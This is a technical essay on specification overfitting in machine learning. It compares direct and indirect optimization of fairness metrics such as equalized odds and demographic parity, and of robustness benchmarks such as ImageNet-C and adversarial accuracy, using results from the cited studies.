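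In 2024, Roth and colleagues expected that the EU's planned product liability rules would make it much harder, perhaps impossible, to hold a provider liable for a system that met the standards. They also questioned whether letting standardization organizations choose the metrics adequately protects the people such systems affect.

### Advice on using a metric

Researchers have given regulators and developers little guidance. Only 15 of the 74 papers in the survey say how people should or should not use the metric when developing a system. Some of the 15 say only that it should supplement ordinary evaluation, and others leave the decision to experts. Three of them (CheckList, CrowS-Pairs and HateCheck) recommend it for debugging, and CrowS-Pairs is the only paper the survey codes as advising against training on its data. Roth and colleagues found concrete, detailed advice in just one paper,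 a comparison of fairness methods for predicting heart disease.

They recommend that researchers who propose a metric explain how it differs from the property people care about, and advise on how to choose a system when metrics conflict. They also say that peer reviewers should not treat an honest account of a metric's limits as a weakness. Researchers who propose a way to improve a metric should measure its effect on other metrics, including the task metric, and could keep some metrics out of development for this purpose. None of these recommendations covers whether developers should optimize a metric directly, indirectly or not at all.

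That last suggestion is the most useful, but it is hard to build into a legal standard. Providers need to know what a standard requires, and they can optimize for whatever they are told. A regulator could publish the type of test and keep the actual cases secret. This would stop providers from memorizing the cases, but not from training on others of the same type.

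## The case for direct optimization, and its record in fairness

When a law or contract sets a figure that a system must reach, developers have good reason to optimize for that figure directly. Some American laws use an 80% rule, which in one version requires a model to select members of each protected group at least 80% as often as people overall. Ordinary training doesn't include such a limit, so a model meets it only by luck. An indirect method may bring the model closer, but the developer finds out how much closer only afterwards, and has no obvious setting to change if the model still falls short.

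Optimizing the metric directly also lets a developer measure the tradeoff between the metric and accuracy. The developer can train one model for each of several limits on the gap between groups, record each model's accuracy, and let whoever is responsible choose among them.

Experiments support the basic claim. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues trained models to predict which communities have high crime rates. Their fairness limit was that no group of communities, such as those with a large Black population, should have a higher false positive rate than communities overall. With ordinary training, the worst-treated group exceeded the limit by 30 percentage points on new data. When they built the limit into training, the excess fell to 2.2 points, and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 17.3%.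 However, the comparison is with making no effort to meet the limit, so it doesn't show whether an indirect method would have done as well.

### How developers target a fairness metric

The simplest method is a penalty. The developer adds the gap between groups to the task loss:

L = L_task + α × gap

The weight α sets the trade-off between accuracy and a smaller gap. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 15 points, and another has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 3 points. With α = 0.1 the totals are 0.115 and 0.123, so training favours the first classifier. With α = 0.5 they are 0.175 and 0.135, so it favours the second. The drawback is that α doesn't directly limit the gap, so a developer who needs a gap below 5 points has to guess a value, train, check the gap and try again if it is too large.

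A constraint with a multiplier automates the guessing. The developer states the limit, and the training procedure works on

L(θ, λ) = error(θ) + λ × (gap(θ) − 0.05)

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and λ, the multiplier, is a weight that changes during training:

1. Start with λ at zero and train as usual. Suppose the gap comes out at 15 points, which is 10 over the limit.
2. Raise λ in proportion to the excess.
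3. Train the classifier further with the new λ, which makes the gap more costly.
4. Repeat. If the gap drops below 5 points, λ falls again, so training doesn't sacrifice accuracy for more equality than the developer asked for.

This process may cycle among several classifiers instead of settling on one. Cotter and colleagues therefore keep a few of them and pick one at random for each case. Two applicants with identical records can then get different decisions, which is a drawback for a method meant to ensure fairness.

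A fairness gap counts decisions, so, like the name-swap metric, it needs a smooth substitute before training can reduce it. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant who would repay, with approval when f(x) is above zero. A wrongful refusal counts as 1 if f(x) ≤ 0 and as 0 otherwise. A common substitute is the hinge, max(0, 1 − f(x)), which shrinks gradually as the score rises:

| Score f(x) | Wrongful refusal | Hinge |
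|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The hinge is never smaller than the true count, so a model that keeps the average hinge below a limit also keeps the refusal rate below it. But the hinge also penalizes the applicant with a score of 0.2, whom the model approves, so a developer who relied on it alone would lose more accuracy than necessary. Cotter and colleagues use the hinge only to adjust the classifier. They use the true rates to adjust the multiplier, so the final result still depends on the metric that matters.

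Developers can also leave the trained model alone and give each group its own cut-off. This needs no substitute objective, because there are only a few cut-offs to set and a developer can try many values and count the resulting decisions. It also makes trade-offs easy to display. For example, a clinic may lack the capacity to treat everyone who would benefit. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests that the clinic could then set the cut-offs of the worst-served groups closer to the clinically best value, though this may lower total benefit. The clinic can plot the choices for which no alternative is better both for patients overall and for the worst-served group.

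### When fairness metrics conflict

A method that hits one fairness metric exactly can miss another by a wide margin. The lender from earlier approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The lender closes the gap by lowering group B's cut-off:

| | Group A | Group B, original cut-off | Group B, lower cut-off |
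|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Approved | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Approved and would repay | 54 | 36 | 39 |
| True positive rate (approved, of those who would repay) | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| False positive rate (approved, of those who would not) | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Repayment rate among those approved | 90% | 80% | 65% |

With the original cut-off, the model satisfies equalized odds because both groups have the same true and false positive rates. Lowering the cut-off equalizes approval rates but makes the error rates unequal, which is specification overfitting.

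No other method could have avoided it, however. If b is the share of a group that would repay, then

approval rate = b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate

When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in approvals equals the difference in their repayment rates, b, multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here the gap is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15 percentage points, the same as the lender started with. With equal error rates, the gap is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which would make it useless. So if repayment rates differ, any useful model that closes the gap must have unequal error rates, whether its developers closed it directly, indirectly or unintentionally.

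The dispute over COMPAS involved a similar conflict, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general result about risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group. Of the people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% go on to have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
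- People who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same rate of the outcome or if prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its outcome rate b. If p is the average score of people with the outcome and q that of people without it, then

b = b × p + (1 − b) × q, which gives b × (1 − p) = (1 − b) × q

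Two groups with the same p and q must therefore have the same b, unless prediction is perfect, with p equal to 1 and q equal to 0.

The conflict between group calibration, equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and demographic parity comes from the approval-rate arithmetic above. Roth and colleagues cite this theorem for it, but demographic parity is not one of the theorem's three conditions.

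Conflicts between fairness metrics make this record hard to interpret. If two metrics could not both have improved, damage to the second is a reason to choose the target metric carefully, not evidence that direct methods are especially harmful. A developer who greatly improves a badly chosen metric will do more harm than one who barely changes it.

### Fairness that fades on new data

A model can also satisfy a fairness limit on its training data and violate it on new people. This is a greater risk for fairness metrics than for accuracy, because fairness metrics depend on small groups. On 10,000 test cases, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.3 points. If only 100 of those cases are members of a minority who would repay, a true positive rate of 90% for them has a standard error of 3 points.

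Cotter and colleagues tried to fix this by fitting the classifier to one half of the training set and adjusting the multipliers, which enforce the limits, on the other half. A large network can memorize its training examples, but the second half influences only the multipliers, one for each constraint. For two versions of the method that rest on idealized assumptions, they proved a bound on the difference between the violation on the second half and the violation on new people. The bound does not depend on how complex the classifier is. It grows with the number of constraints and shrinks with the number of examples in the second half.

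They then tested simpler, practical versions, which the proofs do not cover, on four datasets. The table gives one version's results on new data, averaged over 100 runs. Each cell has the largest violation of any fairness limit, in percentage points, followed by the error rate.

| Dataset | No constraint | Constraint enforced on the training data | Constraint enforced on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
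| Communities and Crime | 30.0 (14.2%) | 2.2 (17.3%) | none (19.9%) |
| Matching business listings | 27.8 (15.6%) | 7.3 (22.2%) | 7.2 (22.1%) |
| Adult (predicting income) | 7.5 (15.6%) | 1.1 (15.6%) | 0.5 (16.9%) |
| COMPAS (predicting reoffending) | 4.6 (35.3%) | 3.8 (35.3%) | 0.4 (37.8%) |

Direct optimization hurt task performance on some datasets but not all. On the Adult data, the ordinary constraint removed most of the violation without changing the error rate. On the first two datasets, the error rate rose by 3.1 and 6.6 points, which meets the definition of specification overfitting. Each row covers only the fairness limits set for that dataset, so damage to other fairness metrics would not appear in these results.

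The COMPAS row shows how a constraint can fail without doing harm. Without the constraint, the model exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on its training data, so the constraint had almost nothing to correct. On new data the violation was over ten times as large. The team had deliberately used a network more complex than the task needed, to bring out this kind of overfitting. Enforcing the limit on separate data nearly eliminated the violation but added 2.5 points to the error rate. Some of that increase probably came from fitting the classifier to half as many examples rather than from enforcing fairness.

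Using separate data made no real difference for the business listings. The procedure did not fully satisfy the limits even on the data used to enforce them, so overfitting was not the main problem.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, found a larger gap between training and test data in image classifiers that predicted whether a person in a photograph had blond hair. The fairness metric was equalized odds between men and women. All three methods in the next table use the same direct procedure, which searches for the best trade-off between error and a constraint on equalized odds, but each uses a different loss. LDAM, an older method, requires a bigger margin between the correct answer's score and the other score for rarer classes. FIFA also takes the size of each demographic group into account. This is meant to make the model less likely to misclassify a new member of a small group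 who differs a little from the few in the training data.

| Loss (strictest fairness setting) | Unfairness, training | Unfairness, test | Balanced error, training | Balanced error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.7% | 20.3% | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| LDAM | 2.3% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| FIFA | 5.3% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 10.7% |

Balanced error is the average of the error rates on blond and other hair. Deng and colleagues do not list it, but it can be calculated from their combined score, which is the mean of balanced error and unfairness. With the ordinary loss, balanced error was almost the same on training and test data, but unfairness tripled from training to test. A developer who compared only the error rates would have missed that increase.

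FIFA removed most of the unfairness, but added three points to the balanced error. The figures probably also overstate its performance, because the team tried many settings for each method and reported those with the best combined score on the test data, and FIFA had more settings to tune. Choosing settings this way would also help to explain why FIFA looks fairer on the test data than in training. Its advantage was smaller on two simpler datasets with logistic regression, and on one of them it was at most about a tenth of a point.

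Roth and colleagues classify FIFA as both direct and indirect, and this experiment illustrates why a developer might want both. The constraint targets the fairness metric, while the margins rest on an assumption about what helps a model generalize to new examples. The constraint with an ordinary loss did badly on the test data, and most of the improvement came from adding margins of any kind.

### Meeting the metric without helping anyone

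The lender could also have closed the gap by raising group A's cut-off until it approved only 45% of that group too. Suppose this turns away ten people who would have repaid and five who wouldn't. Group A is then worse off, and group B gains nothing.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) finds that many current fairness measures lead to levelling down, which makes groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off. When a measure covers only how outcomes are distributed between groups, a correction can target only that distribution, and levelling down counts as much as helping the worse-off group. The paper calls the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because few people chose it, and most fairness research aims to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups. The paper also argues that researchers don't take the measurements they would need to justify levelling down,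 and it proposes a framework based on harms instead.

In the lending example, a developer who minimized error subject to equal approval rates would choose to level down. Lowering group B's cut-off leaves the model correct for 88 people in group A and 78 in group B, or 83% overall. Raising group A's cut-off leaves it correct for 83 and 87, or 85%. Both changes satisfy the constraint, so the developer would choose the more accurate one, which turns more people away.

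One remedy is to change the target to a minimum for each group. For the business listings, Cotter and colleagues required the model to find at least 95% of true matches in each of 16 countries. A developer can't meet that kind of minimum by making the model worse for the other countries. This is still direct optimization, but with a metric that better reflects what people want. However, a lender could reach any minimum true positive rate by approving everyone, so the target would also need a limit on bad loans.

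Direct optimization can also stop a metric from detecting a problem without fixing the problem. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings built from ordinary text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. A common definition of this bias is how far a word leans along the direction from "he" to "she". Removing the component along that direction from each gender-neutral word reduces the measured bias of "nurse" to zero.

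Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for debiasing word embeddings and found that each substantially reduced bias as the method defined it. But the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and the gender associations could be recovered from them. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it may still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", because text about nurses and receptionists has more in common than the pronouns. A system that uses the embedding can pick up the old association from those distances. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods should not be trusted to make a model gender-neutral.

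This gain does not transfer. The experiments show that bias survived, not that another metric got worse, so they are not a case of specification overfitting. They still count against the direct approach, because the target was so narrow that it could be fully met while bias remained. A metric based on the distances between words would have exposed the problem, provided that the developers had not also trained on it.

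### During training or afterwards?

In their heart disease study, Pfohl and colleagues compared training with a penalty for poor performance on the worst-served group to ordinary training with cut-offs adjusted afterwards. A doctor could use the resulting risk estimates to decide whether to prescribe statins. They looked at results by sex, race and ethnicity, and for patients with conditions such as diabetes or kidney disease.

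Their main measure was net benefit, which subtracts needless treatments from useful ones at an agreed rate of exchange:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number rightly treated, FP the number needlessly treated, and t the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. If t is 10%, the benefit of one useful treatment equals the harm of nine needless ones. Suppose a model selects 200 of 1,000 patients for treatment, 60 of whom would otherwise fall ill. The net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140/9, or about 0.044, the same as 44 useful treatments and no needless ones.

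Pfohl and colleagues found that putting fairness into the training objective typically did not improve performance or net benefit. They recommend that developers calibrate risk scores in every group and then choose the cut-offs. They reason that if a score of 10% means a 10% risk in every group, the same cut-off gives each patient the best decision for them, given the information the model uses. Equalizing error rates would usually require different cut-offs, so some patients would get a treatment likely to do them more harm than good, or miss one likely to help. They also warn that ordinary training doesn't guarantee calibration, so developers have to check it in each group.

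The advice assumes that doctors are free to set the cut-off and that errors in recording the disease don't differ between groups. If hospitals miss more heart disease in one group, a score calibrated to their records will understate that group's risk. The study is also an imperfect test of direct optimization, because its training penalty was, on a strict reading, indirect.

A cleaner comparison comes from economics. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, kept the metric fixed and changed only when developers apply it. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers often put that ratio into the loss, so that errors on pneumonia count 99 times as much during training. The alternative is to train with an ordinary loss and apply the ratio to the finished model's predictions. With two possible answers, the adjustment turns a predicted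 probability p into

p′ = 99p / (99p + 1 − p)

A 5% chance of pneumonia becomes 84%, and the system then chooses whichever answer has the higher adjusted figure.

The team tested both methods on chest X-rays, using deep neural networks, and on CIFAR, a standard set of small images, using transformers. They made seven comparisons, each with five training runs per method, and judged both methods by the weighted loss. Weighted training did worse on average in all seven comparisons, even though it directly optimizes that loss. Adjusting afterwards gave a loss 7.0% lower for pneumonia, 1.4% lower for another lung finding and 27% lower for recognizing cats. The difference in actual decisions was smaller. On a score that gives weighted credit for correct answers, adjusting afterwards was 5.8% better for pneumonia but no different for two of the other X-ray findings.

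Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the model's work into learning how likely each answer is and choosing an answer. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. After weighting, a case with a 20% chance of pneumonia should get a prediction of 96%, and one with a 50% chance should get 99%. These predictions are so close that the model gains very little from learning to tell the cases apart. It gains more under the ordinary loss, where the predictions are far apart. However, weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are close to zero or one, so weighted training might do better where the early learning is very easy.

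This is evidence against using the metric to weight training, not against direct optimization in general. The survey's rules also count adjustments to a finished model as direct, and here the adjustment follows exactly from the objective. The paper also reports that weighted training did significantly better than ordinary training with no adjustment, so ignoring how much different errors matter gave the worst result of the three. Ordinary training followed by the adjustment gave the best.

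The paper explicitly sets fairness aside and its experiments did not involve it, but it points to a similar finding in fairness research, that it is better to train an unconstrained predictor and balance outcomes between groups afterwards. Work on direct optimization also continues. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, introduce a smooth substitute for net benefit so that developers can train a model for a particular cut-off. Given the results in *Misaligned by Design*, such a method should be compared with an ordinary model whose predictions developers have adjusted for the same cut-off, because beating an unadjusted model would prove little.

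Another, simpler reason to expect late adjustment to hold up on new data is that it fits very few numbers to the metric. A network trained with a fairness penalty may be able to memorize thousands of people, which two cut-offs can't do. Before Cotter's work, Woodworth and colleagues proposed training a complicated model on one dataset and then fitting a small correction for equalized odds on another. Enforcing constraints on separate data extends this idea to other metrics.

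Late adjustment does not fix a badly chosen metric. Both of the lender's ways of equalizing approvals were adjustments to a finished model, and one of them made some people worse off without benefiting anyone. Late adjustment also usually requires the system to know each person's group when it makes a decision, but the law may forbid this or the data may not record the group. FIFA needs group information only during training.

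Leaving out group membership can also harm people. In an example from *Designing equitable algorithms*, a diabetes model that ignores race and ethnicity misestimates risk for some groups. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening that they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would get one whose expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

Changing a cut-off also adds no information about borrowers. If a model can barely distinguish good borrowers from bad ones in group B, moving that group's cut-off only exchanges wrongful refusals for bad loans. To reduce both, the lender needs a model that predicts better for group B, which may take more data on that group or different training.

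## The case for indirect improvement, and its record in robustness

The main advantage of indirect methods is that they keep the specification metric out of training. If the review company trains its classifier on reviews from more cities and cuisines, and the classifier's pass rate on the name-swap test rises from 92% to 96%, the classifier can't have memorized the test pairs, so the company can still use the test as an independent check.

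Indirect methods also aim at the requirement rather than at one measurement of it. People want a camera system to cope with whatever weather, dirt and lens faults it meets, and no test includes them all. Training on the faults in a test may teach the system only about those. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which image classifiers trained on several kinds of blur could still fail on other kinds, or on the same kind at a different setting. A method that makes a classifier less sensitive to faults in general has some chance of helping with those the test omits.

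Both arguments assume that the method is independent of the test. Robustness research is a good place to check this assumption, since most vision papers in the survey use indirect methods. The experiments below date from 2017 to 2022 and used the image classifiers of those years, so they show how the methods behaved but not how robust image systems are now.

### Penalties on sensitivity

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. One defence is the sensitivity penalty mentioned earlier. Jakubovitz and Giryes applied it by training a finished network further with the loss

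L = L_task + λ × √( Σ (∂z_k / ∂x_d)² )

Here z_k is the network's score for class k and x_d is the value of pixel d. The sum covers all classes, pixels and training images. A large derivative means that a slight change to one pixel changes a score a lot.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalized the sensitivity of the task loss instead of the scores:

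L = L_task + λ × Σ (∂L_task / ∂x_d)²

Neither formula contains an attack, but Jakubovitz and Giryes derived the general form of the earlier example with the 2-point lead. To a first approximation, the smallest change d that fools the classifier satisfies

d ≥ (lead of the correct class) / (√2 × ‖J‖)

where ‖J‖ is the overall size of the derivatives for that image, which the penalty reduces.

They measured d as a share of the size of the image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average d rose from 20.7% to 34.2%, while accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it rose from 1.2% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.2%.

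The penalty did less well against an attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and on MNIST it gave less protection than the penalty on the task loss did. Jakubovitz and Giryes think this is because their penalty limits ordinary (Euclidean) distance, while the attack limits the number of changed pixels. If so, the method worked best where its formula matched the test, as one would expect of a direct method.

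Ross and Doshi-Velez compared their penalty with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked examples, in this case all attacked at the same strength. On attacks designed to fool other models, adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to that strength, while the penalty generally did better beyond it. This supports the argument that indirect methods cover more than the case a developer has in mind. However, the test was not entirely independent, because they chose λ by accuracy on attacked validation images, among settings that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy. Tuning one number this way does use the metric, but it is a much weaker form of optimization than training a network on attacks.

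### Mixed images, rotations and extra data

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. AugMix, the method in the paper of the same name, works as follows:

1. Make three altered versions of an image, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating it or reducing its range of colours.
2. Blend the three versions with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image, so that it doesn't drift too far from a realistic picture.
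4. Repeat the process to get a second mixture, then train the classifier to label the original correctly and give all three images similar predictions.

The loss is

L = L_task + λ × JS(p, p₁, p₂)

where p is the prediction for the original and p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the mixtures. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and is zero when they are identical.

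This resembles the earlier loss for name swaps, which also penalized different predictions for two versions of an input. But that loss used the same kind of change as the test, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept every operation that overlapped with their test out of AugMix, including changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, as well as noise and blur.

Self-supervised learning gives a model an extra task whose answers come from the data. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the classifier to identify the rotation as well as the object. The extra task should make the network learn shapes, because a classifier may recognize a zebra by its stripes but can't tell from stripes alone whether the zebra is upside down.

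On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 76.9%, averaged over 19 kinds of corruption. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 94.7% to 95.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on only one kind of corruption, JPEG compression. Nothing in the rotation task resembles noise or fog, so this is one of the better examples of an indirect method working as intended.

Developers can also train on more images, including loosely labelled ones from a very large collection, or on images that another network generates. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, discussed below, tested the second idea by using image-processing networks to alter training images in ways that make them hard to classify.

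### Results on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure how well classifiers handle corrupted images. They took the test images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as compression, each at five levels of severity. They found that the error of classifiers of the time rose from 22% on ordinary images to 64% on corrupted ones.

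The usual score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption c, a tester adds up the classifier's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = Σ_s E(c, s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c, s)

If a classifier is wrong on 60% of foggy images and AlexNet is wrong on 80%, the classifier's score for fog is 60/80, or 75%. The final score is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

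The AugMix paper compares several methods, all with ResNet-50, a common image network:

| Method | Error on ordinary images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 23.9% | 80.6% |
| Smoothing inside the network (MaxBlur) | 23.0% | 73.4% |
| AutoAugment, a searched set of image operations | 22.8% | 72.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet, with images repainted in other styles | 27.2% | 73.3% |
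| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4% |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9% |

AugMix improved both measures, although its network seems to have trained for longer than the standard one, which may account for some of the gain. In a separate test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, random operations alone cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and the full method, which also includes the loss term that encourages similar predictions, lowered it to 11.2%.

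Stylized ImageNet lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points, so it meets the definition of specification overfitting even though it is an indirect method. It was also not fully independent of the test, because Hendrycks and colleagues changed two of its settings from the original values and report that this lowered the corruption error by 0.6 points.

The generated images could do much more harm. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports results for four image-processing networks, used without any other augmentation:

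| Network that altered the training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 82.4% |
| EDSR | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| VQ-VAE | 60.3% | 78.3% |
| U-Net | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| CAE | 56.7% | 86.4% |

The VQ-VAE version had the best corruption score but lost more than 14 points of accuracy on ordinary images. This is severe specification overfitting, even though the method never trained on the test corruptions. U-Net and CAE made both scores worse, so they are failures rather than cases of specification overfitting.

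Checking only accuracy can miss other damage. Mixup trains a classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. On CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks, it reduced the error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 23.5% and left ordinary error almost unchanged. But the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 5.7% to 13.9%. For a developer who chose Mixup to improve robustness and also cared about calibration, this worse calibration would also be specification overfitting.

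### Methods that resemble the test

Excluding the test corruptions from training may not be enough to keep a test independent. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Shifting and other geometric changes helped a great deal, while colour changes didn't help. Their method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and shifted copies look blurred when overlaid.

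AugMix blends copies in the same way. Its score for motion blur improved by 18 points, more than for any other corruption except contrast, even though Hendrycks and colleagues had deliberately left out blurring.

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without the augmentations under study. They described each image transformation t by f(t), the average change it causes in the network's internal representation of an image. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

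distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

where a ranges over a large sample of the method's transformations and c over versions of the corruption. The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, error on images with impulse noise (scattered pixels of extreme brightness) stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise.

The team trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. Classifiers whose training images came closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of the test, but distance did not predict the error for changes in brightness.

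If resemblance explains much of the improvement, a test with unfamiliar corruptions should show smaller gains. Mintun and colleagues therefore wrote 30 new corruptions and built a second test from the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a classifier with standard training would do about equally well on both tests, and they chose the ten corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The error rates in the next table aren't divided by AlexNet's, so they can't be compared with the earlier scores.

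| Method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new test | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

Every method kept only part of its gain on the new test. AugMix and Patch Gaussian are especially useful to compare because their scores on ImageNet-C are almost identical. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to part of each image, and Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so under the survey's rules it is arguably direct. Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept about three fifths.

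This fits the idea that methods closer to a test produce gains that transfer less. But it is only one pair of methods, and they also differ in how many kinds of change they apply. AugMix combines many operations, and Mintun and colleagues observe that the broader methods generally did better on the new test. A method that applies many kinds of change is more likely to include one that resembles an unfamiliar corruption.

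Average error on the new test was still lower than with standard training, so most of the lost gain is improvement that did not transfer. On some individual corruptions, however, error rose. On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian cut error on the original corruptions from 27.0% to 17.0%, but raised it from 42.9% to 59.5% on images with the colour fringes that some lenses produce. On the ImageNet version, Stylized ImageNet raised error on one new corruption, sparkles, from 32.4% to 37.0%. Both cases meet the definition of specification overfitting.

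The size of the gains also depends on which corruptions the new test includes. If one noise corruption and one that blanks out squares of the image are removed, error is 57.4% with standard training, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. AugMix still helps, but its gain falls to about three points.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five classifiers that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Some had newer designs and others had extra training data. Three of the five had lower error on the new test than on ImageNet-C. Another, trained on a very large set of loosely labelled images, had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new test.

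This suggests that extra data and better designs may bring more general robustness, but similar scores on both tests don't show that a gain has transferred. Testing for transfer requires a baseline for each classifier. The five include one matched pair, EfficientNet-B0 with and without Noisy Student, a training method that combines augmentation with other techniques. Noisy Student reduced the error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 points on the new test, so its gain was also smaller on the new test.

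Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruptions like data and keeping some kinds for a final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for validation, but these are too similar to the other 15 to serve as a held-out specification. For the same reason, a company that trains on name swaps would learn little from testing on nickname swaps.

### Attacks that miss the weakness

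Resistance to attack is harder to measure than resistance to fog. The goal is to measure accuracy under the worst change an attacker could make within some limit. Testers can't try every possible change, so they search for harmful ones. If the search finds a harmful change for 30 images out of 100, the classifier appears to be 70% accurate under attack. A better search might find one for 95 of them, which would leave 5%. Measured accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true accuracy, and a method can raise the measured figure by making the search fail.

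Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Standard attacks use the gradient to find changes to an input that increase the classifier's error. Seven of the defences seemed strong because they made the gradient unhelpful, without removing the weakness. Attacks that accounted for this defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

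An earlier defence called distillation failed in a similar way. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that gradients in the distilled models were often so close to zero that a standard attack returned the original image unchanged. When they tested the distilled models on images altered to fool other models, the apparent robustness disappeared.

If the specification metric is accuracy under a particular attack, these results are gains that do not transfer to a stronger attack. If the metric is accuracy under the worst possible change, the apparent gain was an estimation error. In either case, the results count as specification overfitting only if accuracy on ordinary images or some other metric also fell. Revealing the problem took a different attack rather than new images, because the problem has little to do with memorizing test cases.

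Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is blocking the search. For instance, an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so a failure means something is wrong with the attack. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. They argue that the checklist can't be conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. It had become another specification that a defence could pass without being robust.

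Measurements can also make a model look worse than it is. Some attacks keep changing an image until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that, against classifiers with a gradient penalty, these attacks often turned one handwritten digit into something that looked like another. Because the classifier's "mistake" was often reasonable, they evaluated these attacks by asking people to judge the images instead of measuring accuracy.

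### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined did not rely on obstructing the search, and both were forms of adversarial training, which is a direct method when the test uses the same kind of attack. In the version that held up best, the objective is

minimize over θ: average of max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ)

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, x is an image, y is its label and δ is a permitted change. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way still classified 47% of images correctly under the same team's attacks. The study shows that a direct method can produce a real gain, but it doesn't sort defences by directness, so it can't show that indirect defences are generally worse.

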